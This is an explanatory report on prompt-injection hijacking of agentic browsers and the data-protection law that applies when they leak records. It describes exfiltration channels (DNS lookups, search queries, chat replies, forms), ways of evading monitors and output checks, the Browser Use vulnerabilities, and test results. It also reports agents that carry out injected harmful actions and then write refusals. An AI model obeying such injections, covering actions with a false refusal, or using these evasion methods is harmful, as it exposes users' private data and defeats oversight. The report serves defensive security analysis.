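An agent that can write messages can send private data to the attacker as an ordinary message from the user. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Instagram. The attacker sent the user a direct message containing an injection. When the user later asked the agent to summarise the latest message or the Instagram page, the agent collected the names of contacts or pieces of other conversations. It could send these out in a web address or, if it had a tool for operating the page, as a reply in the same Instagram chat.

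The attacker must be able to contact the user on a service where the agent can both read and write. Many services meet this description, and Trail of Bits lists Slack, LinkedIn, Reddit and GitHub among those that display text from other users.

A reply of this kind never leaves Instagram, so a rule that kept the agent from carrying data between origins would not stop it. On the company's network, the only visible destination is a site the employee was already using. The employee could notice the message in their account, but it appears under their own name.

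### DNS lookups and search queries

The remaining two channels in Trail of Bits' demonstrations can work even when the agent may visit only approved sites. Before a browser connects to a site, it looks up the host name's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Trail of Bits had an agent try to open nonexistent host names that contained the private data, under an approved domain. No page could load, but the DNS lookup had already sent the data out of the computer.

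The attacker has to be able to see the lookup. In this demonstration the domain belonged to somebody else, so the method worked only if the DNS traffic was unencrypted and the attacker could watch it, for instance on a shared network. If the agent can look up names under a domain that the attacker owns, the lookup eventually reaches the attacker's own name server, even if it is encrypted on the way. A host name can have at most 253 characters, so this method is more practical for stealing a password than a database. The lookup would appear only in DNS logs, if the company keeps them, and not in a log of web visits, because no visit took place.

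In the search channel, the agent searches Google for the private data together with rare search terms. The attacker reads the query in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in. For this to work, the agent must be able to use a search engine, and Google must show the attacker's page for those rare terms. The agent never contacts the attacker's site, and on the company's network the search looks like an employee using Google.

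Trail of Bits reports that the models' training was no real obstacle, and that the firm could usually get around the products' restrictions because so many ordinary tools can send data out. It did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders cannot check which of them still have these weaknesses.

### Leaks in which the agent sends no private data

An attacker can also obtain private data even if the agent never sends it. Trail of Bits built a page with a sign-in link for an account belonging to the attacker. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. Anything the user then typed or saved there, thinking the account was their own, went to the attacker.

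In a subtler method, the attacker infers what the user wants to know from the links the agent chooses. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a research agent why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. On a medical page, the agent finds an extra reference link to the attacker's site. The site offers one link on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms, and the agent picks whichever is more useful for its task. The next page divides the chosen topic further. The attacker sees only which links the agent requests, but each choice narrows down the user's question.

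A choice among *k* links can reveal at most log₂ *k* bits, so a choice among four reveals up to two. In a test with four links, the agent made a visible choice in 98.7% of trials, and the choice identified the right topic in 93.8% of those. Liang and colleagues then built a system that presents such choices in sequence. On 500 questions from the website StackExchange and 378 turns of conversation, it recovered the concepts in users' queries with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses items or adds wrong ones. The attack needed about six choices per query.

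Four defences for agents changed the results by less than 0.03. They look for malicious instructions or outgoing sensitive data, and this attack contains neither. The study tested research and coding agents such as Codex and OpenHands, not agentic browsers logged in to accounts. The method recovers the subject of a question, or a person's interests over many questions, so it could reveal that a claims handler was looking into a particular disease, but it would be a very slow way to copy 1,200 records.

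### Why monitoring can miss the transfer

Companies often use data-loss prevention software, which scans outgoing traffic for marked documents or patterns such as card numbers. Other tools look for unusual destinations or sign-ins from new devices. A hijacked agent in the user's own browser needs no new sign-in. If it also sends the data to a familiar service over an encrypted connection, a monitoring tool that cannot read the traffic has little to distinguish the transfer from the user's own work.

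Checking the agent's final answer to the user helps even less. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages whose titles or descriptions contained an injection. The agent leaked a secret in about 89% of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, a safety check on the final answer found nothing wrong, because the answer was a normal summary and the leak happened in a separate request.

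The 89% figure probably overstates the danger to current products, because the researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave it almost no system instructions and put the secret directly in the text it was reading. The finding about the safety check depends much less on the model, since a check applied only to the answer cannot detect a request the agent made before answering.

Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the secret across several requests. By their measure, this reduced the amount leaked in any single request by 73%, and it got past simple data-loss prevention that examined requests one at a time. The requests still appeared in the record of network traffic, which the researchers used to establish when a leak had happened. A company that decrypts traffic and compares requests over time could find some of these transfers. A list of 1,200 diagnoses in plain text, sent to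 an unfamiliar site, would be one of the easier ones to find.

### Browser Use in May 2025

Some of the best-documented weaknesses are in an early version of Browser Use, because its code is public. In May 2025, Mudryi and colleagues published a white-box assessment of it, meaning that the testers could read the source code. They chose Browser Use because it was popular and scored highest, at 89.1%, among the agents they compared on a benchmark of web tasks. They found two serious vulnerabilities.

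The first flaw was in how the software enforced its list of allowed domains. A user could restrict the agent to certain sites, and the software was supposed to check each address against the list before opening it. But a web address can include sign-in details as well as a host name, and the check could mistake one for the other. An attacker could write an address that passed the check as an approved site but connected the browser to an outside site or a service on the company's internal network. Mudryi and colleagues considered this critical because the list was the software's only security mechanism of its kind.

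The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-47241. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 because an attacker needs no account and no action by the user, and the loss of confidentiality could be high. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 4.0, or medium. Browser Use's developers corrected the check in version 0.1.45.

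The second vulnerability, which Mudryi and colleagues scored at 8.8, exposed the user's passwords. To protect them, Browser Use showed the model placeholders and substituted the real passwords when the model typed those placeholders into a page. This kept passwords from the company that ran the model, but the software did not check which website would receive them. An attacker could inject an instruction for the agent to type its placeholders into the attacker's page, and the software would fill in the real passwords.

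Mudryi and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a dummy username and password and an agent running GPT-4o. They asked the agent to read the issues, or problem reports, in a GitHub repository where one issue contained the injection. The software added to the risk by placing a page's text at the end of the model's input, where models tend to give it extra weight. The assessment reports no fix for this second vulnerability. Both findings concern version 0.1.44 of a fast-changing project, so they show how a safeguard can fail but may not describe Browser Use today.

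### From the claims system to the attacker

In the invented incident, the claims handler's agent starts by comparing prices on the supplier's page, and the injection enters its interaction history along with those prices. The agent then uses the handler's open session to retrieve members' records from the claims system.

The agent's software extracts the names and diagnoses from the pages and adds them to the history. If an outside company runs the model, as is common, the agent also sends the records to that company's servers as part of its normal operation. The same would happen if the handler had asked for the records, but here it creates another copy of 1,200 people's medical information that the insurer did not intend to make.

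Next, the agent opens the outside website, types the records into the site's form and submits it. The form has room for all the records, which would not fit in a web address. The browser encrypts the submission and sends it from the handler's computer over the insurer's network. In this invented case the insurer does not decrypt such traffic, so its network log shows the name of the outside site, the time and the amount of data, but no diagnoses. The website's server decrypts the submission and stores the records where the attacker can read them.

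## How often hijacks succeed in tests and in real use

In the invented incident, the claims handler's agent obeys the first injection it meets, but real agents ignore many injections. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Published rates run from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences between tests in who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had, which safeguards were running and what counted as success.

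### Attempts, scenarios and successes

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of browser use. Anthropic built 110 scenarios, each containing an injection attack that the agent reads in a screenshot or in a page's text, and ran each scenario ten times. A program checked whether the attack had worked. The agents ran inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's products, first without safeguards and then in "auto mode", which adds a detector that inspects incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

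| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

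Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of individual attempts, but in 9% of scenarios at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Because the second rate is more than three times the first, quoting either without saying what it measures can mislead readers about how safe the model is.

Claude Cowork always runs the detector, so the configuration without safeguards is not available to its users. The other configuration uses auto mode, the strongest setting. Someone who uses the detector without auto mode presumably faces a risk between the two. Anthropic also chose scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, so the rates apply to an agent that has already reached a hostile page and don't measure how often that happens.

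Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. Wang and colleagues used an exact-match rule, so a run that leaked half a record was a failure for the attacker. WebTrap reported separate rates for reaching the attacker's goal and for doing so unnoticed. A test that checks only the agent's answer can also miss successful attacks, because some agents carry out the harmful action and then write a refusal.

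### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Anthropic's browser test uses a fixed set of attacks that professional testers developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then used the same attacks on newer models. The company warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks and still be hijacked by new ones.

An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to what the agent does. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, and it made 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 without the detector, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against the same model was 90.93%. With the detector on, the success rate was 0.39%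 for the first version and 18.21% for the stronger one.

The stronger attacker also changed the order of the models. The older attacker succeeded less often against Opus 5 than Fable 5.1 (2.68% versus 9.26%), but the stronger one succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.93% versus 56.87%). A buyer relying on the older attacker's results would have chosen the model that was more vulnerable to the stronger one.

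Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually does not know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and is more likely to be discovered with repeated attempts. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast. They apply less to a browser that anyone can install and practise on, as Zenity Labs did, although the attacker in the invented incident could not have practised on the insurer's claims system.

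Some tests fall between fixed and fully adaptive. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic has used an internal "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines many techniques already known to work. A person may still invent a technique it does not include.

A company hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher wunderwuzzi then hijacked the same combination in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a website (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). This was a targeted attack on a coding agent, so it doesn't provide a success rate for browsing agents. But it does show that a system can score perfectly on a fixed test and still have a serious weakness that the test missed.

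### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high risk over many attempts. Let *p* be the probability that one hostile page hijacks the agent, and *n* the number of hostile pages it reads. The agent resists one page with probability 1 − *p*. If each page is an independent trial, it resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one hijack is

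1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The formula's predictions depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, and test results show that this assumption often fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier Claude model after one, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The table compares the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate with the testers' measurements, and adds Fable 5.1 from the browser test.

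| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, more so as the number of attempts grows, because successes cluster in certain scenarios. In the browser test, all 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 came from 10 of the 110 scenarios. Suppose an agent is never hijacked in nine out of ten situations and is hijacked in 10% of attempts in the tenth. Its average rate is 1%, so the formula gives an attacker who makes 100 attempts a 63% chance of success. If the attacker makes all 100 attempts in one randomly chosen situation, the actual chance is about 10%.

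Dependence between trials can also raise the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure increases *p*, which the formula treats as constant. Successes can also cluster. If 50 employees use the same agent and it reads the same hostile page for each of them, an injection that works on one will probably work on many. A company's average number of hijacks is *n* × *p* whether or not the trials are independent, so clustering means fewer days with hijacks but more hijacks on those days.

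The other unknown is *n*, which counts only hostile pages. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the invented insurer has 500 employees whose agents each read 200 pages a day, that one page in 10,000 is hostile, and that 1% of hostile pages succeed. The chance of at least one hijack is then about 10% on a single day and 86% over 20 working days. If only one page in a million is hostile, the 20-day figure falls to 2%. Vendors' tests provide estimates of *p*, but the insurer's risk depends just as much on *n*.

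If a test records no successful hijacks in *N* independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. For the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in auto mode, that limit is 0.27%, and an agent with that rate would have a 24% chance of at least one hijack over 100 hostile pages. Attempts within a scenario resemble one another, so it may be more realistic to count the 110 scenarios instead of the attempts, which raises the limit to 2.7%. Both calculations assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

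### Mind the Web

The highest rates come from outside researchers who wrote attacks for particular agents. For *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a harmless-looking travel site called City-Explorer, where visitors could leave comments. They posted comments and images containing injections, then asked an agent, as a user would, to summarise or analyse the page. They tested OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, OpenOperator and Do Browser, an extension that works in the user's own browser.

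The researchers presented the attacker's goal as a helpful step towards the agent's task, such as consulting a better source for the summary the user had requested, rather than ordering the agent to abandon the task. They call this a task-aligned injection, and used it to pursue nine kinds of goal, from stealing data to trapping the agent in an endless loop.

In one demonstration, Browser Use opened the computer's "hosts" file, a local list of network names and addresses, and submitted its contents to the attacker's server. This file rarely contains secrets, but the same access could reach files that do. In another, Do Browser posted a message on the user's Twitter account that appeared to be the user's confession to stealing money. Do Browser also revealed and sent out a Facebook password that the browser had filled in automatically, and joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone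 on.

Operator was harder to exploit. It usually asked the user before submitting a comment, but when the user had said they were stepping away and wanted the task handled "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment without asking. A user's wording alone can therefore weaken a safeguard.

Shapira and colleagues ran Browser Use 20 times for each combination of model and attack goal, using models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks meant to redirect the agent to another site or stop it from working succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials. Attacks meant to steal a file or post on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%.

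Sixteen successes in 20 trials is 80%, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The researchers also reworded some of the harder injections for particular models, so the rates apply to an attacker who has had time to prepare. The study is good evidence that a public comment was enough to hijack agents using models from 2024 and early 2025, but its results give little indication of the rate against an agentic browser at the end of 2026.

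### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger study that covers newer models and many more kinds of work. It uses more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks and the rest are ordinary work that tests whether an agent is still useful. The attacks are either "indirect", where an outsider hijacks an agent working for an innocent user, or "direct", where the user is the attacker.

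An automated attacker chose the wording and placement of each injection and revised failed attempts. People then reviewed the results. A program determined whether each attack had succeeded by inspecting the simulated service, for example by checking whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. This method catches agents that carry out an injected instruction and then refuse it. Chen and colleagues often saw this behaviour in agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits.

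One attack in the benchmark resembles the invented incident. The attacker plants a forged email thread that suggests the user has already approved releasing some data. The agent reads the thread, infers consent, retrieves confidential customer records from Salesforce and sends them to the attacker. In another attack, which uses a browser, the attacker posts a link in a Slack channel and vouches for it with a direct message in a colleague's name. The agent opens the link and downloads malware. In both cases, the attacker supplies the evidence that a cautious agent might look for before acting.

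Indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's Agent Development Kit, at 55.7%. Claude Code was the most robust agent overall, but attacks on it succeeded more than 25% of the time. These rates are far above those in Anthropic's browser test, partly because Chen and colleagues optimised an attack for each goal, whereas Anthropic reused attacks made for an older model. Chen and colleagues also tested general and coding agents, with models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than the agentic browsers that people install.

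The study's detailed results are more useful for assessing browsing agents than its headline rates. Injections in the agent's surroundings, such as an email or web page, worked less often than injections in its tool descriptions or reusable instruction files. Agents seem to trust web pages less than their own tools and instructions. Email, messaging and calendar services were more vulnerable than payment and shopping services, where agents often ignored even obvious injections. Agents were also worse at preventing data theft, which requires them to track information over several steps, than at refusing to produce harmful text. They are therefore relatively bad at resisting a hijacker who tries to make them send records by email.

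### Vendors' figures for late 2026

The companies that make browsing agents and their models publish different measures, and outside researchers fill some of the gaps.

| Model or product | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, auto mode | 0% | Success of fixed browser attacks, ten attempts per scenario |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | 1.0% | Success within 15 attempts in coding, tool and graphical tasks |
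| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan | 9.2% | Success within 15 attempts on the same benchmark |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | Robustness to indirect injection, so higher is better |
| Comet, Wang and colleagues | 9 of 9 runs | Leaks of insurance data into an imitation Google Form |

OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for defense against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Taken as failure rates, these are 2.87% and 0.01%, so the model did far worse with outside content than with attacks typed in directly. The 2.87% is close to Fable 5.1's 2.64% in a browser without safeguards, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally safe, because OpenAI's number is a general robustness score and Anthropic's is a success rate for browser attacks.

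Gray Swan's benchmark tests several companies' models against the same 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they worked on many models in its public competitions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from outside Anthropic. Against most of the others, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time.

That comparison is still imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking filters but without its specific protections against injection. It tested other models through their public services, which may or may not include safeguards. Models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic left them out. The scenarios do not include browser use as a separate category.

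Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable either. When Opus 5 was new, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The September figure for the same model is 4.8%, but by then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and had begun including cases in which its filters hand a request to an older model.

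Those handovers also affect the browser results. When a filter detects a sensitive subject such as hacking, Fable 5.1 passes the session to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. This happened in about 16% of browser attempts without the injection safeguards, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8 accounted for 20 of them, and roughly one in six of the sessions it took over was hijacked. A company that buys an agent for its newest model may therefore be relying on an older one during an attack.

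Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. This is reassuring, but the overall success rate is then of little use for estimating how often serious thefts succeed, because it counts a trivial injection the same as the loss of 1,200 medical records.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes what the company believes is the only benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor is a security company reporting on its own benchmark, and one successful attack isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic's figures are also slightly out of date, since its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

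### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses

Tests start with the agent already viewing a hostile page. In real use, an attacker must first plant the injection, an agent must read and obey it, and the data must reach the attacker. Evidence that one step happened does not show that the next one did.

Zenity Labs, LayerX, Trail of Bits and Forever Security have all shown that commercial products could be hijacked, and Shapira and colleagues did so using test accounts and their own website. In these demonstrations, the researchers play both attacker and victim. The demonstrations prove that the attack route exists, but they provide almost no evidence about whether criminals use it.

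Attempts in the wild are injections planted where other people's agents may find them. Researchers can look for them by scanning public web pages for hidden instructions, but a scan doesn't show whether any agent obeyed. Some of the instructions found may be jokes or attempts to influence a search summary. Scans also miss injections in emails, private documents and pages behind a sign-in. A count of hostile pages helps to estimate *n* in the formula for repeated exposure, but not *p*.

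A confirmed loss also requires a real victim, a record connecting the injection to the agent's actions, and evidence that the data left. Such cases are much harder to find. Chen and colleagues refer to a growing number of real incidents in which attackers made AI agents leak access keys, delete data or start unauthorised transactions, but they are writing about agents of every kind. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. That figure is not specific to browsing agents and does not show how many breaches there were. Cross also points to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the user, but the existence of the flaw does not show that anyone used it to steal data. None of this evidence documents criminals stealing a real user's data through a hijacked browsing agent.

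A lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence that thefts are rare if victims are likely to notice and report them. Suppose each theft has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance that *N* independent thefts all stay hidden is (1 − *d*)^*N*. If half of all thefts become public, five would all stay hidden only 3% of the time, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that there have been very few. If only one in a hundred becomes public, 300 would all stay hidden about 5% of the time, so a lack of reports would rule out little.

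For quiet data theft, *d* is probably low, since neither the user nor the company's monitoring may notice anything unusual. A company that does find the leak may blame a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Victims are likely to notice purchases, strange posts and changed passwords, and to complain about them. A lack of complaints is therefore better evidence against widespread attacks of this kind than against quiet data theft.

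If thefts are rare, it may be because agents are resisting the injections they meet, or because few criminals are trying, perhaps because stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work well enough. Resistance should keep thefts rare for as long as agents' defences keep up with new attacks, but if few criminals are trying, thefts could rise quickly without any change in the agents. Test results are a reason for caution, since attackers who prepared for a particular agent have repeatedly done much better than fixed tests suggested.

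## When a leak triggers data protection and disclosure law

When the hijacked agent in the hypothetical incident sends out the members' records, several laws apply to the insurer, each with its own deadlines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the 600 members in Spain, US health-privacy rules cover the 600 in one US state, and securities rules may require the company to tell its investors. Legislators wrote most of these rules before browsing agents existed, so regulators have to decide who is responsible when software leaks data on an attacker's instructions.

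### What counts as a breach

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name beside a diagnosis qualifies, and health data get extra protection as a "special category". Processing means any operation on personal data, automated or not, so it includes an agent reading a page of the claims system. A controller is the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data are processed. The insurer is a controller because it decides why it keeps claims records and which software its staff use on them. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

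A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it or disclosure of it. Most of these definitions appear in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, on a cyberattack against Bulgaria's tax agency.

The definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, and European regulators already treat an email to the wrong person as a breach. The invented insurer would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that its security held because nobody broke into a server. A leak can meet the definition even without an attacker. If an employer's agent leaked real people's records with no injection, as BrowserOS did with test data, the employer would have to treat the leak as a possible breach.

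A hijack that exposes no personal data falls outside this definition, although it may break other rules.

### Why the agent's acts count as the organisation's

An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a controller or a processor. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a guide that Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) published in February 2026, treats an agent as one of the means a controller uses. A controller is whoever chooses the purposes and means of processing, so an organisation that chooses an agent remains responsible for the processing. It must comply with the GDPR, manage the new risks and judge whether the effects on people are proportionate.

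The guide says an agent's access to personal data may come from the system's design, its configuration or its users' requests. According to the AEPD, the controller contributed to the design, even if only by selecting the product. In the invented incident, an attacker made the request for members' records. The guide classes prompt injection as a threat from "unauthorised processing", but still lists the measures against it among those a controller or processor should consider.

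The insurer could try to blame the claims handler. The AEPD describes this temptation to hold the human supervisor responsible, after a failure, for faults in the wider system. Users and supervisors should have clear, limited responsibilities, but the controller must still take care in designing the processing and selecting the agent. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice held in a 2024 ruling on the German legal publisher juris that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority made the mistake.

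In the UK, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) bases responsibility on the decision to use an agent. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's report on agentic AI, accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO adds that agents should not count as legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

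The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February 2026 of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users can connect to many of their apps and accounts. MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* reports that the authority advised against using such tools. The advice implies that people can prevent harm by choosing not to use an agent, but it is not a ruling on who is liable. Regulators differ on the urgency, since MLex reports that the head of the UK authority called agentic AI a future concern.

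The result is similar under the American law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

### The developer's share

An agent's supplier may share the responsibility, depending on what data it receives. Under the AEPD's analysis, a provider that runs an agent as a service and handles personal data for the controller is a processor. An outside service that only supplies facts such as opening hours, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role under data protection law. In the invented incident, the company that runs the model receives the pages of members' records, so it would normally be the insurer's processor.

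A processor must keep the data secure, follow the controller's instructions under a contract and report any breach to the controller. If the controller and processor are both responsible for the same damage, Article 82 lets an injured person claim the full amount from either. The one that pays can then recover the other's share. A developer that sells software but never handles the data is neither a controller nor a processor, and the GDPR gives an injured person no direct claim against it.

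Sending records to the model company can also be a breach if no proper contract covers it. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* describes how a medical practice employee entered patients' data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The Dutch authority called sharing such data with a technology company a major violation of privacy. The hypothetical insurer might therefore have to assess two disclosures, one to the attacker and one to the model company.

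The ICO asks more of developers because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent or fix its faults. It considers suppliers responsible for good governance before sale and for providing a system that suits the customer. This argument is weaker for an insurer with a security team than for a home user. But even a large customer cannot retrain the model or rebuild the browser's separation between sites, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that this separation differed greatly between the products.

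The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties directly on software makers. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, including browsers, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It is less clear whether this covers every successful prompt injection, because language models' general tendency to follow outside text is not the same as a specific flaw in one product.

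None of these duties releases the organisation that deploys the agent from its own obligations. The AEPD advises that organisation to set out in the contract how the parties divide their obligations. The contract may decide who finally bears the cost, but it doesn't stop a regulator or an injured member from pursuing the insurer.

### Security before a leak: Article 32

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures that provide security appropriate to the risk, even before anything has gone wrong. They may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article mentions encryption, the continuing confidentiality of systems and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

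Regular testing is difficult with an agent. The AEPD points out that the same input may produce different actions over time, because a different token or a short delay in an outside service can change the agent's next steps. It therefore considers checks before deployment "fragile". An insurer that tested its agent once, at purchase, would have little evidence of how the agent behaved months later with an updated model.

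### Notice to the authority: Article 33

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A notice sent after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. The controller need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, whatever the level of risk.

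The 72-hour clock starts when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, defines this as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, according to IR-OS's *GDPR 72-Hour Breach Notification Checklist*. A first suspicion does not start the clock if the controller investigates promptly.

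It can take time to be certain that a hijacked agent has leaked data. The invented insurer's access log and network log could each have an innocent explanation, but once the security team matches them, it has good reason to believe that the records have left the insurer's systems. The team does this at 15:00 on Tuesday, so the notice is due by 15:00 on Friday. If the team had matched the logs on Monday evening and then waited for a manager's approval to call it a breach, the AEPD could treat the insurer as having been aware since Monday.

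The 72-hour notification period excludes the 29 hours and 50 minutes before the insurer confirmed the leak. A regulator may still hold that delay against the insurer under Article 32, because under the GDPR's preamble organisations should have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred.

The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the insurer's response, and give the approximate number of people and records affected. If the insurer does not yet know exactly which records the agent sent, it can notify in stages. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

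### Notice to individuals: Article 34

If a breach is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them directly, in plain language and without undue delay, but sets no deadline in hours or days. The hypothetical insurer would almost certainly have to inform its 600 Spanish members, because leaked diagnoses can expose people to discrimination, embarrassment or blackmail and, unlike passwords, cannot be changed.

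A controller need not write to people if the recipient cannot read the data, for example because of encryption, or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If individual letters would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The exception for unreadable data does not help the insurer, because the attacker can read the records.

### The proposed 96-hour deadline

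The European Commission proposed looser rules on breach notices on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to report only higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both changes in February 2026.

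The EU has not adopted these changes. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the Parliament had settled its own position. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still apply.

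The proposal would make little difference to the invented insurer. Its deadline would move from Friday to Saturday at 15:00, and a theft of diagnoses would probably meet the higher threshold anyway. The longer deadline would matter more when a security team needs several days to work out what an agent did.

White also reports that the Commission wants companies to file their notices through one EU-wide portal for several kinds of incident report, while the governments prefer a portal in each country.

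### Compensation and fines: Articles 82 and 83

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation. A claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. The Court of Justice has ruled that the damage need not reach any particular level of seriousness.

Article 83 of the GDPR sets the maximum fines. A company that breaks the rules on security or breach notices can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the GDPR's basic principles, the maximum is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Secure handling of data is both a specific duty under Article 32 and a basic principle in Article 5, so an authority may apply the higher maximum to a security failure. If the hypothetical insurer had a turnover of €5 billion, the two limits would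 be €100 million and €200 million.

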